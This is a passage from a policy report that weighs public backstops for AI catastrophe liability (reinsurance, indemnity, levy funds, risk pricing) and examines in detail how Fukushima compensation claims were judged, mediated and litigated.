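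TEPCO survived but remains financially weak. It must pay for compensation and dismantling while also trying to raise its share price enough for its shares to cover the cost of decontamination. It is so short of cash that it has cut investment in growth to almost nothing, which makes the higher share price even harder to reach.

The government was probably right to avoid an ordinary bankruptcy in the spring of 2011, because existing law would have left many victims with little or nothing. But parliament could have changed that law by August, and the case for sparing the banks then rested mainly on financial stability. Ministers had to weigh this during an emergency, when lenders faced immediate losses while customers would pay over decades. A country that decides in advance where victims rank among creditors, and which lenders must take losses before the public pays, would not have to negotiate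 with the banks during an emergency.

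## Choosing the form of state backstop

Japan's government chose how to support TEPCO after the reactors had melted down. A government that plans ahead can reinsure private insurers, promise to pay claims above a company's own insurance, or run a fund that collects a levy. The United States has done each of these for a different industry:

| Form | Example | Who pays first | What releases public money | Charge in advance | Recovery afterwards |
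|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance | Terrorism | Private insurers | The Treasury certifies an attack | None | Surcharge on commercial insurance |
| Indemnity | Space launches | The launch company's insurer | Claims exceed the required insurance and Congress provides the money | None | None |
| Levy-funded scheme | Vaccines | The fund | A successful claim | Tax on each dose | The tax continues |
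| Rescue | Fukushima | The company, until its money runs out | A political decision | Little or none | Whatever a new law imposes |

### Reinsuring the insurers

American commercial policies used to cover terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and most then stopped offering the cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which makes insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and shares their losses in return. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) explains how it would work:

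1. Businesses claim on their own policies, and their insurers pay.
2. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses. Terrorism losses for the whole year must also exceed $200 million.
3. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance in the programme.
4. The Treasury repays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible.
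5. In later years, the Treasury recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of insurers that had no losses.

Suppose the $12.9 billion attack on the wholesalers counted as terrorism, and three insurers had each covered a third of it. If each insurer collects $10 billion a year in relevant premiums, each bears the first $2 billion of its $4.3 billion loss and a fifth of the remainder. The Treasury pays the rest, about $5.5 billion in total. It must then recover 140% of that, or $7.7 billion, so the payment is in effect a profitable loan.

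Larger attacks cost taxpayers more. If an attack did $90 billion of insured damage and the deductibles came to $30 billion, the Treasury would pay $48 billion and insurers would bear the other $42 billion. Under the law, the industry is meant to bear only about the first $53 billion, so the Treasury would have to recover only about $16 billion. The Treasury could choose to recover more through a surcharge of up to 3% (Webel 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*).

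The Treasury has never certified an attack, so these rules are untested. Insurers collected about $73 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025 and paid the government nothing for its cover.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate unanimously passed its own extension in September. The bills differ, so the two chambers still had to agree on one version (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). House leaders scheduled a vote for the week of 7 December, according to Newsroom America.

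Expiry dates force Congress to review a programme, but they can also leave gaps in coverage. TRIA's 12-day lapse in January 2015 triggered clauses in some policies that excluded terrorism if the federal programme ended. An AI law should therefore keep covering policies sold before its expiry date.

TRIA would do little for the victims of an AI disaster. An attack counts as terrorism only if somebody committed it to coerce the public or the government, which rules out attacks by AI agents acting on their own. A terrorist attack with a pathogen could qualify, but Webel says most commercial policies exclude biological damage, and the Treasury reimburses only what insurers pay. A wholesaler with no cyber policy would also get nothing. A version of TRIA for AI would reach more victims if it reinsured developers' compulsory liability insurance, because victims can claim on that insurance without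 having bought a policy.

### Paying claims above a fixed layer

An American launch company must have insurance or other financial security for damage to outsiders, up to the "maximum probable loss" that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates. The FAA's rules aim to set this figure high enough that the chance of damage exceeding it is less than one in ten million. The government promises to pay claims above that figure, and SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that Congress's annual defence bill would extend this promise until September 2028.

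The promise covers up to $1.5 billion in 1989 money, or roughly $4 billion today, and the company is liable again for anything above that. According to PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026), the government can pay only if Congress has provided the money or approved the payment. As under Japan's 1961 Act, victims therefore depend on a vote after the accident.

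The government offers the indemnity mainly for commercial reasons. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems Insurance and Indemnification Considerations* (2025) cites official concerns that private insurers have limited capacity and that some foreign launch companies have unlimited state cover. AI developers could make the same argument about Chinese competitors. That argument supports subsidising an industry, but it doesn't show that the subsidy would make anyone safer.

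This approach is attractive for AI because the required insurance would depend on how dangerous the activity is, so a developer of small, limited models would need little. But the FAA can model where debris might fall and count the people living there, whereas nobody can calculate a one-in-ten-million loss for an AI model. Even for rockets, government auditors have told the FAA to review its method, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Urges FAA Update Methodology For Third Party Launch Indemnification*. If the estimate is too low, the company buys too little insurance and taxpayers carry more of the risk for free.

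### A fund that collects a levy

In the early 1980s, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the vaccine business, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation programme, which opened two years later. Injured people must claim from the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

A tax on each vaccine dose pays for the programme. The rate is 75 cents per disease prevented, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress set both $250,000 figures in 1986 without linking them to inflation, and each would have to be around $740,000 today to be worth as much.

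The law calls for a decision within 240 days. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Congress had limited the court to eight of the officials who decide these claims, and claims for injuries outside the programme's table of presumed injuries often require expert evidence. The fund had billions of dollars in reserve, so a shortage of money did not cause the delays.

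An AI levy would suit injuries that occur steadily. The five developers in the earlier pool example have combined revenue of $100 billion, so a 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year. That would cover the $1.3 billion dosing error in about 16 months, but covering the wholesalers' $12.9 billion would take almost 13 years. A levy-funded scheme therefore needs the power to borrow to cover disasters.

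*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether public money should underwrite private AI risks at all, because AI doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does. This is a stronger objection to free reinsurance or indemnity than to a levy, because a levy makes the industry and its customers pay.

### Does public money make developers careless?

Moral hazard is the weakening of care that follows when someone else bears the loss. How much of it a backstop creates depends on who loses money first and what the state charges. Take the earlier developer with $20 billion of reachable assets, which could halve its 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by spending $300 million a year. The state promises to pay whatever the developer does not:

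| Public promise | Yearly fee without the measure | Yearly fee with it | Developer's total saving | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, after the developer has lost its $20 billion | $0 | $0 | $100 million | No |
| Free, and spares the developer's assets | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Flat fee, after the developer has lost its $20 billion | $800 million | $800 million | $100 million | No |
| Fee that follows risk, after the developer has lost its $20 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $500 million | Yes |

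The first promise leaves the developer's incentives as they would be with no scheme, and the second makes them worse. The flat fee covers the state's risk but doesn't reward the developer for adopting the measure. It can still stop a developer from releasing a model that would earn less than the fee, so it discourages some risky activity without making the rest safer.

Existing public schemes mostly charge nothing or a flat rate. The vaccine tax is the same for every manufacturer of a given vaccine. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power output. Such a fee might lead an owner to build a smaller reactor, but it could not reward better maintenance.

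Trout and colleagues call the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The same design would probably be more harmful for AI, because AI developers create the hazard that the state would be covering. An office owner with cheap terrorism cover may spend too little on guards, but doesn't create the threat of an attack.

### Is an unspoken promise worse than a written one?

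A government without a backstop may still pay after a disaster. Eleven days after the 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created a fund for the victims, which paid out about $7 billion. This was quick and generous, but families bereaved by the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had received nothing comparable. Such payments depend on how much attention a disaster gets and how much money politicians feel able to spend.

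Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse a bailout or disaster relief when a critical industry is involved. If so, large AI developers already have a public guarantee of uncertain size, and they pay nothing for it.

Suppose the owners of the $20 billion developer think there is a 60% chance that the government would save the company with its assets intact. They expect to lose only 40% of $20 billion in a disaster, so the safety measure is worth $40 million a year to them. A law that made the owners lose everything first would raise the measure's value to them to $100 million, and adding a fee based on risk would raise it to $500 million. A law that guaranteed the owners' investment would reduce it to zero.

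A developer has more reason to take care if the government has not said whether it would rescue the company than if rescue is certain. But this silence also leaves victims unsure whether anyone will pay them, and the government gives up its chance to charge a fee or set conditions. A written promise is better if it protects victims and leaves the developer's owners and lenders to take their losses.

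Ministers would also have to keep to the written terms. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A government would face great pressure in a stock market crash to save shareholders as well as victims. It could resist more easily if the law already let an administrator keep a failed developer's essential services running under new ownership.

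### Proposals for an AI backstop

In the CSIS study, Gregory Allen recommends preparing a federal layer above private insurance and the industry pool, as in the Price-Anderson Act, but introducing it in stages. He warns against authorising a backstop "in the dark", so the government would first collect data on AI incidents and identify which losses insurers exclude. Congress could then judge how much public cover was necessary.

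He also wants the law to define the type of model failure it covers, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. He cites as a warning the Merck dispute over NotPetya, in which the parties fought over roughly $1.4 billion and did not settle until January 2024. But "model failure" is a risky trigger, because if a criminal used a model to make a pathogen, the developer might say the model had worked as designed.

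A free state backstop can encourage risk-taking for years before anyone claims on it. Allen argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the private market developed well enough that it never paid out, but that is true only of payments. Waiting for data is also risky, because a disaster could happen first and lead to an improvised rescue. By the time Congress had several years of incident data, much of it would describe obsolete models.

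Congress could reduce that risk by authorising loans to an industry pool now. In the earlier example, the surviving developers owed the wholesalers $12.4 billion and might take seven years to pay. The government could pay the wholesalers at once and collect seven equal annual instalments from the developers. At 4%, interest would come to about $2 billion, which the law could add to the developers' bill. Taxpayers would then lose money only if the developers failed to pay.

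Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also models government-backed cover on Price-Anderson, and develops a pricing model and oversight rules. Henson's examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars. Public cover seems less necessary in these areas than for a catastrophe. Most car crashes are separate events, so an insurer can learn from them and adjust its prices. A shared fault that made thousands of cars crash on one day would be a better reason to involve the state.

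### Pricing a risk that nobody has measured

To set a fair fee, the state needs to know how much harm a disaster would do and how likely it is. Two of the proposals address these separately.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026, AI Frontiers) would adapt for AI a yearly exercise from the terrorism programme. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what their policies would pay. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017. The whole programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year.

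An AI version could estimate what insurers would owe if agents erased the records of 3,000 wholesalers. This would reveal concentrations of risk that no single insurer could see, and might prompt some cheap precautions. But it wouldn't estimate how likely the scenario is, so the state could learn that an attack would cost $100 billion without knowing whether to expect one every ten years or every thousand. It would also count only insured losses, and so miss most of the harm to uninsured businesses.

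Carpenter and colleagues point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001 and now supports a thriving insurance market. This is encouraging evidence that insurers can learn, but the market operates with free federal reinsurance. The Congressional Research Service says it is uncertain whether terrorism cover would remain available and affordable without that reinsurance.

Trout's "insurer of last resort" scheme is designed to estimate the probability of disasters. Developers above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts would answer a regular survey about how likely each one was. These experts would include the developers, who know things about their models that nobody else does.

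An honest answer could raise a developer's own fee, and other experts might answer carelessly. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Here is an invented example:

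| Yearly chance of the disaster | Experts who chose it | Average prediction of that share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 30% | 45% | −0.41 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 50% | 45% | +0.11 |
| Above 1% | 20% | 10% | +0.69 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share. Experts who answered "above 1%" score highest, although they are a minority, because their answer was twice as common as the group expected. Each expert also earns a second score for predicting the others' answers accurately.

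This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that other experts have seen some too. They will therefore expect the worried answer to be more common than the group predicts, so they can expect the best score by giving it. The reasoning holds only if the expert believes most of the others are also answering honestly.

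Trout suggests several defences against dishonest developers:

- Independent experts would greatly outnumber developers.
- The agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee.
- Developers that agreed on their answers would face heavy fines, and whistleblowers would earn rewards.
- Participants could not run their own survey of experts just before the official one.

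If the agency ignores a developer's answers about its own models, the developer gains nothing directly by understating their risk. It might still exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models to raise their fees, so the payments for honesty would have to be large enough to outweigh that temptation.

The larger problem is that the method rewards sincere opinions, which may be wrong. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, the fee can still be far too low even when they all answer honestly. The agency can't check the estimates against events either, because one year without a disaster is consistent with an annual risk of 1% or of 0.001%.

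The agency must also decide how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose 90 experts put the yearly chance at 0.01% and ten put it at 2%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.21%. For an $80 billion public layer, the fee would be $8 million a year using the median and $167 million using the mean. The mean gives the ten higher estimates much more weight, and the agency can't tell from the survey whether they deserve that weight.

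The fee also depends on what the survey covers. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends basing the fee on that amount. If the survey covered nothing else, two developers who used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards, which is the flaw he identifies in the nuclear fees. To avoid this, the experts would have to assess each developer's safeguards separately, and somebody would first have to inspect them.

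Investors could provide another estimate. A catastrophe bond pays them interest, but they lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If the state sold such bonds for a small part of its layer, the interest investors demanded would indicate how likely they thought a disaster was. They would also want extra payment for uncertainty, so the estimate would probably be too high. Trout and colleagues add that outsiders know much less than developers, and that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

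The fee does not have to be exact to improve safety. In the earlier example, the developer breaks even on the measure if its fee falls by $200 million, half the correct reduction. But if the state underestimates the risk tenfold, the fee falls by only $40 million and the developer doesn't buy the measure. The state can be fairly confident that good safeguards deserve a discount but much less confident about its size, so it should also require the most important precautions directly.

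### Conditions the state can attach

A state that promises money in advance can demand something in return. The most useful conditions would be:

- **Audits.** An inspector whom the state or the insurer chooses examines each developer's safeguards, including those for models in internal use.
- **Incident reports.** A 2026 Illinois law already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The backstop could use the same deadline and include near misses.
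- **Security standards.** Developers protect their model weights against theft and isolate agents during tests.
- **Private money first.** Developers keep their compulsory insurance and their contributions to the industry pool up to date.
- **Access for government testers.** Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's biological or cyber capabilities, which no private inspector could produce.

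A developer's failure to meet a condition should never cancel its victims' compensation. The wholesalers couldn't have known that a developer was late with an audit. The state should pay them in full and then recover the money from the developer. If it discovers a breach before any disaster, it should charge the developer higher fees or fine it. It could also refuse to cover a new model until the developer has fixed the problem, provided that releasing or testing a model without cover is illegal.

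### When the loss is too large for the state

TRIA caps the insured losses it covers at $100 billion a year. Beyond that, neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay. The Treasury asked insurers to model one attack on nuclear plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion. If all of those losses fell under the programme, victims would receive at most 42% of the amount they were insured for. Congress has not raised the cap since 2002, although it would be nearly $180 billion if adjusted for inflation.

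A ceiling makes the state's commitment easier to budget for, but Congress could face irresistible pressure to exceed it. Japan raised the limit on its Fukushima bonds three times. An AI law could instead set in advance the order in which claims are paid. Medical care and support for bereaved families might come first, followed by households' losses and then businesses' lost trade. The state could pay the businesses over many years.

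Losses from a severe pandemic would exceed even that. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States came to more than $10 trillion, about twice what the federal government collects in a year. When nearly everyone is a victim, taxpayers and victims are largely the same people, and no scheme can fully compensate them. The government could still give fixed payments to those who lost most, as it might after a war.

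Smaller countries would reach their limits much sooner, and an American developer could harm many people who live in them. An American backstop might pay only for losses in the United States, as the terrorism programme largely does. Other governments could respond by requiring developers to buy cover for local victims before selling there, but this wouldn't help victims of agents that escaped from a laboratory abroad. Treaties would have to settle which state pays.

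No payment can compensate for human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments too are judgment-proof against such risks. A fee could still make developers more careful, and the state could spend the money on prevention. He proposes using it to match developers' contributions to safety research, with larger grants for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, the state would add $12 million to a project if four developers each gave it $1 million, but nothing if a single developer gave it $4 million.

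## How Fukushima claims were processed and disputed

TEPCO was liable for the accident, and it also judged most of the claims. It wrote the forms, checked the evidence and decided what to offer, following guidelines that a government committee had written but could not enforce. Victims who disliked an offer could go to a public mediator or to court, but most never did.

Two invented examples show how this worked: a family of four from Namie, a town just north of the plant, and the owner of a fishing boat in Soma, farther up the coast.

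### The family's claim

The parents and their two school-age children left home in March 2011 with almost no luggage. In April, TEPCO and the government agreed on a provisional payment of ¥1 million per household, which TEPCO later deducted from the full award. Such advances totalled ¥156 billion, according to TEPCO's September 2026 progress report.

The full claim began with a 60-page form. Feldman (2015), in *Compensating the Victims of Japan’s 3-11 Fukushima Disaster*, notes that many claimants were living in temporary shelters and could submit it only in person or by post. Some people thought TEPCO wanted to discourage claims, and the company soon shortened the form. A 2012 manual by Japan's bar federation and a disability forum warned that many disabled evacuees lacked even basic information about compensation.

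Small expenses were the easiest claims to process. TEPCO's *Compensation (Damages caused by evacuation order etc.)* set standard rates of ¥5,000 per person for each trip within the prefecture and ¥8,000 a night for lodging. A family of four that moved three times within the prefecture could claim ¥60,000 for travel. If the family had spent more, it could claim more, but TEPCO would then check the actual cost.

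The family could not claim for everything at once, because TEPCO opened the categories one by one:

- **August 2011:** distress, lost wages, medical checks and the cost of evacuating
- **February 2012:** cars
- **March 2013:** the house, its land and its contents
- **November 2013:** farmland
- **April 2014:** the extra cost of buying or renting a home elsewhere
- **July 2014:** repairs to family graves

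The parents waited two years to claim for the house they had lost and three years for help with a new one. That help was fairly generous. Homes usually cost more where evacuees resettled, and TEPCO paid part of the difference on top of the old house's value.

TEPCO's July 2026 report to the committee gives average settlements for four-person households from the most contaminated zone. They received ¥79 million for distress, lost wages and other personal losses, and ¥7.9 million for household goods. Owners received another ¥49.7 million for land and buildings, and those who claimed for a new home received ¥32.1 million. A family that received all four averages would have about ¥169 million. A family that had rented would have about ¥87 million before any help with a new home.

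Some losses had no obvious price. Researchers from Waseda University surveyed 9,384 Namie residents in 2013 and found that many three-generation households had split up because they could not find a big enough home, leaving grandparents living alone.

### The boat and the farm

Fishing off Fukushima stopped after the accident, so boat owners lost their income, and TEPCO had to estimate how much they would have earned. According to Miyazaki's 2021 volume, it took the value of each boat's catches over the previous five years, dropped the best and worst years, and averaged the other three. If the catches had been worth ¥8 million, ¥10 million, ¥11 million, ¥12 million and ¥15 million, the average would be ¥11 million a year.

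Federations of fishing cooperatives hired lawyers to negotiate for their members, which spared the boat owner much of the work, but he still needed detailed records for all five years. The method also treats fishing only as a source of income. In 2014, one real fisherman from Soma told the anthropologist Satsuki Takahashi that he had been working on building sites since May 2011, had not been on a fishing boat since the earthquake, and doubted he would end his days as a fisherman.

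Farmers who kept selling also lost money, because buyers paid less for food from Fukushima. A rice farmer could claim the fall in price multiplied by the quantity sold. Suppose a sack sold for ¥13,000 before the accident, and prices across Japan have since fallen by 5%. Without the accident, the farmer would have expected ¥12,350. If buyers pay only ¥11,500, the loss is ¥850 a sack, or ¥425,000 on 500 sacks.

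Farmers often disagreed with TEPCO about what losses the accident had caused. According to a farmers' group, TEPCO initially accounted for young fruit trees yielding more each year, but later stopped. TEPCO often paid nothing if a farmer sold less but the price stayed the same. One dairy farm lost six cows in six months after switching to bought feed, and TEPCO denied that the accident had caused the deaths.

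Claimants could need records from before the accident. A November 2025 casebook of mediated settlements describes a rice farmer in Sukagawa who claimed compensation for 2020 to 2022. He had taken back some fields he used to rent out, so he was growing more rice. TEPCO wanted proof that he had been renting them out before the accident, and agreed to pay only after he produced a land-use document from 2008.

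### Guidelines without legal force

Japan's 1961 Act allows the government to set up a reconciliation committee after a nuclear accident. The committee that met in April 2011 included prominent law professors and published its main guidelines that August. The guidelines listed the kinds of loss TEPCO should pay for and gave standard sums for some of them, so that each victim would not have to prove everything from the beginning. They also allowed some indirect claims, such as those from a business that had lost a customer or supplier it could not replace.

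The guidelines were meant to help the parties settle and did not bind TEPCO, the victims or the courts. According to the official summary, a loss the guidelines did not list could still qualify if a victim showed that the accident had caused it.

Ryoichi Yoshimura, an emeritus law professor who examined the guidelines in 2025, thinks they set lower sums because they were voluntary. The committee's chair, Yoshihisa Nomi, told a meeting that the system would stop working if TEPCO flatly refused to pay, so the committee had to choose amounts that TEPCO could reasonably accept. Although TEPCO was free to ignore the guidelines, it then argued in mediation and in court that these amounts were the most it owed.

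Yoshimura also suspects that concern about public spending kept the sums low, since the state was financing TEPCO's payments. In March 2012 a deputy industry minister told officials that there was no money tree, that the cost would end up in electricity bills or taxes, and that the guidelines had to draw a line somewhere. These remarks are good evidence of what one politician wanted, but they don't prove that the committee acted on them.

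The standard sum for distress was ¥100,000 a month for each evacuee. The committee borrowed its approach from compensation for traffic accidents, for which Japanese courts had many precedents. Evacuees objected strongly. Unlike most victims of traffic accidents, they had been displaced from their homes, and whole towns had been emptied. The committee might have chosen better if it had listened to more victims. TEPCO's staff often spoke at its meetings, but by Yoshimura's count victims addressed it directly only once while it was drafting the original guidelines and their early supplements.

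### How zone boundaries set the sums

The government divided the area around the plant into zones, and the total for distress depended mostly on which zone a person had lived in. The committee raised most of the totals in December 2022, after TEPCO had lost a series of lawsuits. Here are the standard sums for a family of two adults and two children:

| Where the family lived | Until December 2022 | Since December 2022 |
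|---|---|---|
| Difficult-to-return zone, where people could not go home for many years | ¥58 million | ¥63.2 million |
| The two less contaminated evacuation zones | ¥34 million | ¥45.2 million |
| Emergency preparation zone, where residents had to be ready to leave | ¥7.2 million | ¥9.2 million |
| Voluntary evacuation area, with no order to leave | ¥0.96 million | ¥1.2 million |

The first two rows assume that the family lived within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi. The third excludes the town of Naraha, which had more generous terms. In the difficult-to-return zone, each person's current ¥15.8 million consists of ¥8.5 million for 85 months of disrupted life, ¥7 million for the loss of their community and surroundings, and ¥300,000 for the ordeal of evacuating. In the next two zones, the community payment is ¥2.5 million, so the total is ¥11.3 million.

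Namie contained all three evacuation zones, so a family there could have received ¥24 million more than friends across a boundary. Officials drew the zones according to radiation levels, but contamination was uneven, and some homes in a higher-paying zone were less contaminated than homes in a lower-paying one. Takao Suami, a law professor who worked with Namie's residents, argues in Miyazaki's volume that the boundaries divided the community and probably made it harder to rebuild.

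The most bitter dispute was over the voluntary evacuation area. About 1.5 million people lived there, in cities such as Fukushima and Koriyama, and most of them stayed. Some committee members wanted to pay nothing where the expected dose was below 20 millisieverts a year, the government's threshold for ordering evacuation. Nomi replied that the committee was judging whether fear was reasonable, not what dose was safe. The committee accepted his principle, but the payments it set in December 2011 were small: ¥400,000 for each child or pregnant woman and ¥80,000 for everyone else. Someone in the audience challenged the ¥80,000 payment by asking the members whether they would want to live in Fukushima for that amount.

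For a family that left, ¥80,000 covered little of the expense. Typically the father kept his job in Fukushima while the mother took the children elsewhere, so the family had to pay for two households. Free housing for most of these families ended in March 2017.

### Disputing an offer

A family that thought TEPCO's offer was too low could send TEPCO more evidence and ask again, apply to the ADR Center (Japan's public mediation body for nuclear damage claims), or sue.

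Asking TEPCO again for compensation was the simplest choice, but the company would still be judging its own liability. Feldman reports that some victims compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse and refused to claim from TEPCO at all.

The ADR Center opened in September 2011. A family filled in a fairly short form, and a junior lawyer investigated the claim. A mediator, usually a practising lawyer working part-time, then held a session in person or by phone and proposed a settlement. The mediator started from the committee's guidelines but could depart from them. For example, from February 2012 the Center's own standards allowed extra money for evacuees who were disabled, pregnant or separated from their families.

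Mediators could also accept weaker evidence than TEPCO did. One man in Namie had earned cash by helping on other people's farms, and TEPCO said it could hardly recognise his loss without tax returns or receipts. According to Minamisoma city's digest of settlements, the Center proposed payment after hearing from him and the person who hired him, and he received a year's lost income. Another man, in his late fifties, lost his job when the accident damaged his employer's business. He received four years' pay because he was unlikely to find another job.

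The Center was soon overloaded. It had 28 investigators in 2011 and needed 193 by 2013, according to its staffing figures. Its founders expected cases to take three months at most. In 2025, the average time from the start of a review to the mediator's proposal was still 9.1 months, according to the Center's report for that year, even though far fewer people were applying.

Speed also conflicted with accuracy. Feldman describes the anger in July 2014 when an internal document emerged instructing mediators to calculate a claimant's loss and award only half of it. Officials, who had denied that the document existed, reportedly justified the rule by the need to decide cases quickly, without fully investigating what had caused each loss. The need for speed is a reason to use standard sums, but it doesn't justify keeping the standard secret from claimants.

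### The Namie mediation

A more basic weakness of the ADR Center was that either side could reject its proposals. Government officials designing the center considered making them binding on TEPCO alone, but dropped the idea because TEPCO repeatedly said it would respect the proposals.

TEPCO kept its word at first and accepted every proposal. In 2013, the town of Namie applied on behalf of about 15,000 residents who wanted more compensation for distress. In March 2014, the Center proposed paying each of them an extra ¥50,000 a month for two years. TEPCO refused, arguing that a uniform increase would depart from the guidelines and be unfair to evacuees from other towns. The Center kept urging TEPCO to accept but gave up in April 2018, by which time hundreds of the residents had died.

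The proposal would have cost about ¥18 billion. TEPCO was right to worry that residents of other towns would ask for the same, but paying the extra money to all of the roughly 81,000 people from the evacuation zones would have cost about ¥97 billion, just over 1% of what TEPCO has now paid for victims' losses.

The refusal affected other cases too. Yuki Ashina, a lawyer who has represented evacuees, writes in Miyazaki's volume that the Center began to propose smaller settlements, hoping TEPCO would accept them. Some claimants ended up with less than TEPCO would have paid them directly. Mediation still worked for most individuals, and about 79% of the Center's closed cases ended in settlement. It failed when thousands of people with the same complaint applied together, although one decision for all of them would have saved the most time.

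### Higher awards in court

A court could force TEPCO to pay and could consider a victim's particular circumstances. In August 2014, the Fukushima District Court ordered TEPCO to pay ¥49 million to the family of an evacuee who had killed herself. TEPCO pointed to her earlier psychological problems, but the judges attributed 80% of the responsibility to the stress of the accident. TEPCO did not appeal.

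Lawsuits were slow and expensive, and Japan had no class action procedure for these cases, so each victim had to join a suit by name. More than 12,000 people had done so by August 2019. Many of them also sued the state, and the Supreme Court found it not liable in 2022. Their claims over the size of TEPCO's payments were much more successful.

Courts were especially critical of the committee's sums for the voluntary evacuation area. In 2018, a Kyoto court awarded ¥600,000 for children and pregnant women and ¥300,000 for others. In 2019, a Yokohama court awarded ¥1 million for children and pregnant women, ¥600,000 for the parents looking after them and ¥300,000 for everyone else. In its September 2020 judgment against TEPCO and the state, the Sendai High Court set its own standard sums, higher than the committee's, instead of assessing each plaintiff separately.

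After supplementing its guidelines in December 2013, the committee left them unchanged, saying it should wait until the judgments were final. Judgments in seven of the group suits became final in March 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear TEPCO's appeals. The committee then asked five legal experts to compare the judgments, and it adopted its fifth supplement on 20 December 2022.

### The fifth supplement

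The supplement mainly added a payment for people whose communities still existed but had changed greatly. Until then, only residents of the difficult-to-return zone had received a standard sum of this kind. TEPCO had often argued in court that a community recovered once its roads and shops were restored. The committee disagreed, and counted personal relationships, local culture and the natural environment as part of what people had lost.

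The supplement also covered the evacuation itself, when people fled without knowing how much radiation they faced, and the anxiety of those who stayed for weeks in contaminated areas before the order to leave. It turned several of the ADR Center's extra payments into general rules. Someone who was disabled or cared for a disabled relative could now claim another ¥30,000 a month from TEPCO without going to mediation. The committee repeated that its sums were not a ceiling and told TEPCO to respect mediators' proposals.

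Under its January 2023 payment table, TEPCO offered people who had already settled the difference between the new sums and what they had received for the same losses. The family in our example could claim another ¥5.2 million, nearly twelve years after leaving home.

About 1.48 million people became eligible for additional compensation. Most had lived outside the evacuation zones, where the standard sum for an adult rose from ¥80,000 to ¥200,000. By the end of May 2026, TEPCO had received claims from about 1.37 million people and paid nearly all of them, according to its report on the additional payments. It was still trying to reach those who had not claimed, some of whom had moved or belonged to households whose registered representative had died. It had advertised in newspapers and on television, opened temporary offices in 41 places and sent staff to help elderly people with their forms.

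Yoshimura credits the plaintiffs with winning money for more than a million people who never sued, but he thinks the committee did too little. It kept December 2011 as the end of the period for the voluntary evacuation area, although some courts had chosen later dates, and it did not enlarge the area. TEPCO offered ¥100,000 to adults in southern Fukushima and in one town in the neighbouring prefecture, but only after the governing parties asked it to.

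He also says the supplement widened the differences between zones, which is only partly true. For our family of four, the gap between the difficult-to-return zone and the next two zones fell from ¥24 million to ¥18 million, while the gap between those two zones and the emergency preparation zone grew from about ¥27 million to ¥36 million.

### The totals at 31 July 2026

To pay out its ¥11.74 trillion, TEPCO had made about 3.14 million payments to individuals and 504,000 to businesses by the end of July 2026, not counting the provisional ones. These are numbers of payments, not of people, because most victims claimed several times. TEPCO's figures for agreed claims, which differ very slightly from the amount paid, show where the money went:

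| Category | Agreed amount |
|---|---|
| Distress of evacuees | ¥1.34 trillion |
| Voluntary evacuation area | ¥0.47 trillion |
| Evacuees' lost wages | ¥0.28 trillion |
| Medical checks, travel and similar costs | ¥0.30 trillion |
| Sales lost to shipping bans and fear of contamination | ¥2.16 trillion |
| Other business losses | ¥1.37 trillion |
| Houses, land and other property | ¥1.51 trillion |
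| Help with new homes | ¥0.51 trillion |
| Fukushima residents' health fund | ¥0.03 trillion |
| **Victims' losses, subtotal** | **¥7.97 trillion** |
| Decontamination | ¥3.77 trillion |
| **Total** | **¥11.74 trillion** |

Almost a third of the money TEPCO paid went to cleaning up land, not directly to victims. TEPCO's summary counts it as compensation to businesses, so businesses appear to have received about twice as much as they did. The largest category of victims' losses was lost sales, many of them by farmers and food companies that radiation had barely reached. Distress payments to evacuees totalled considerably less.

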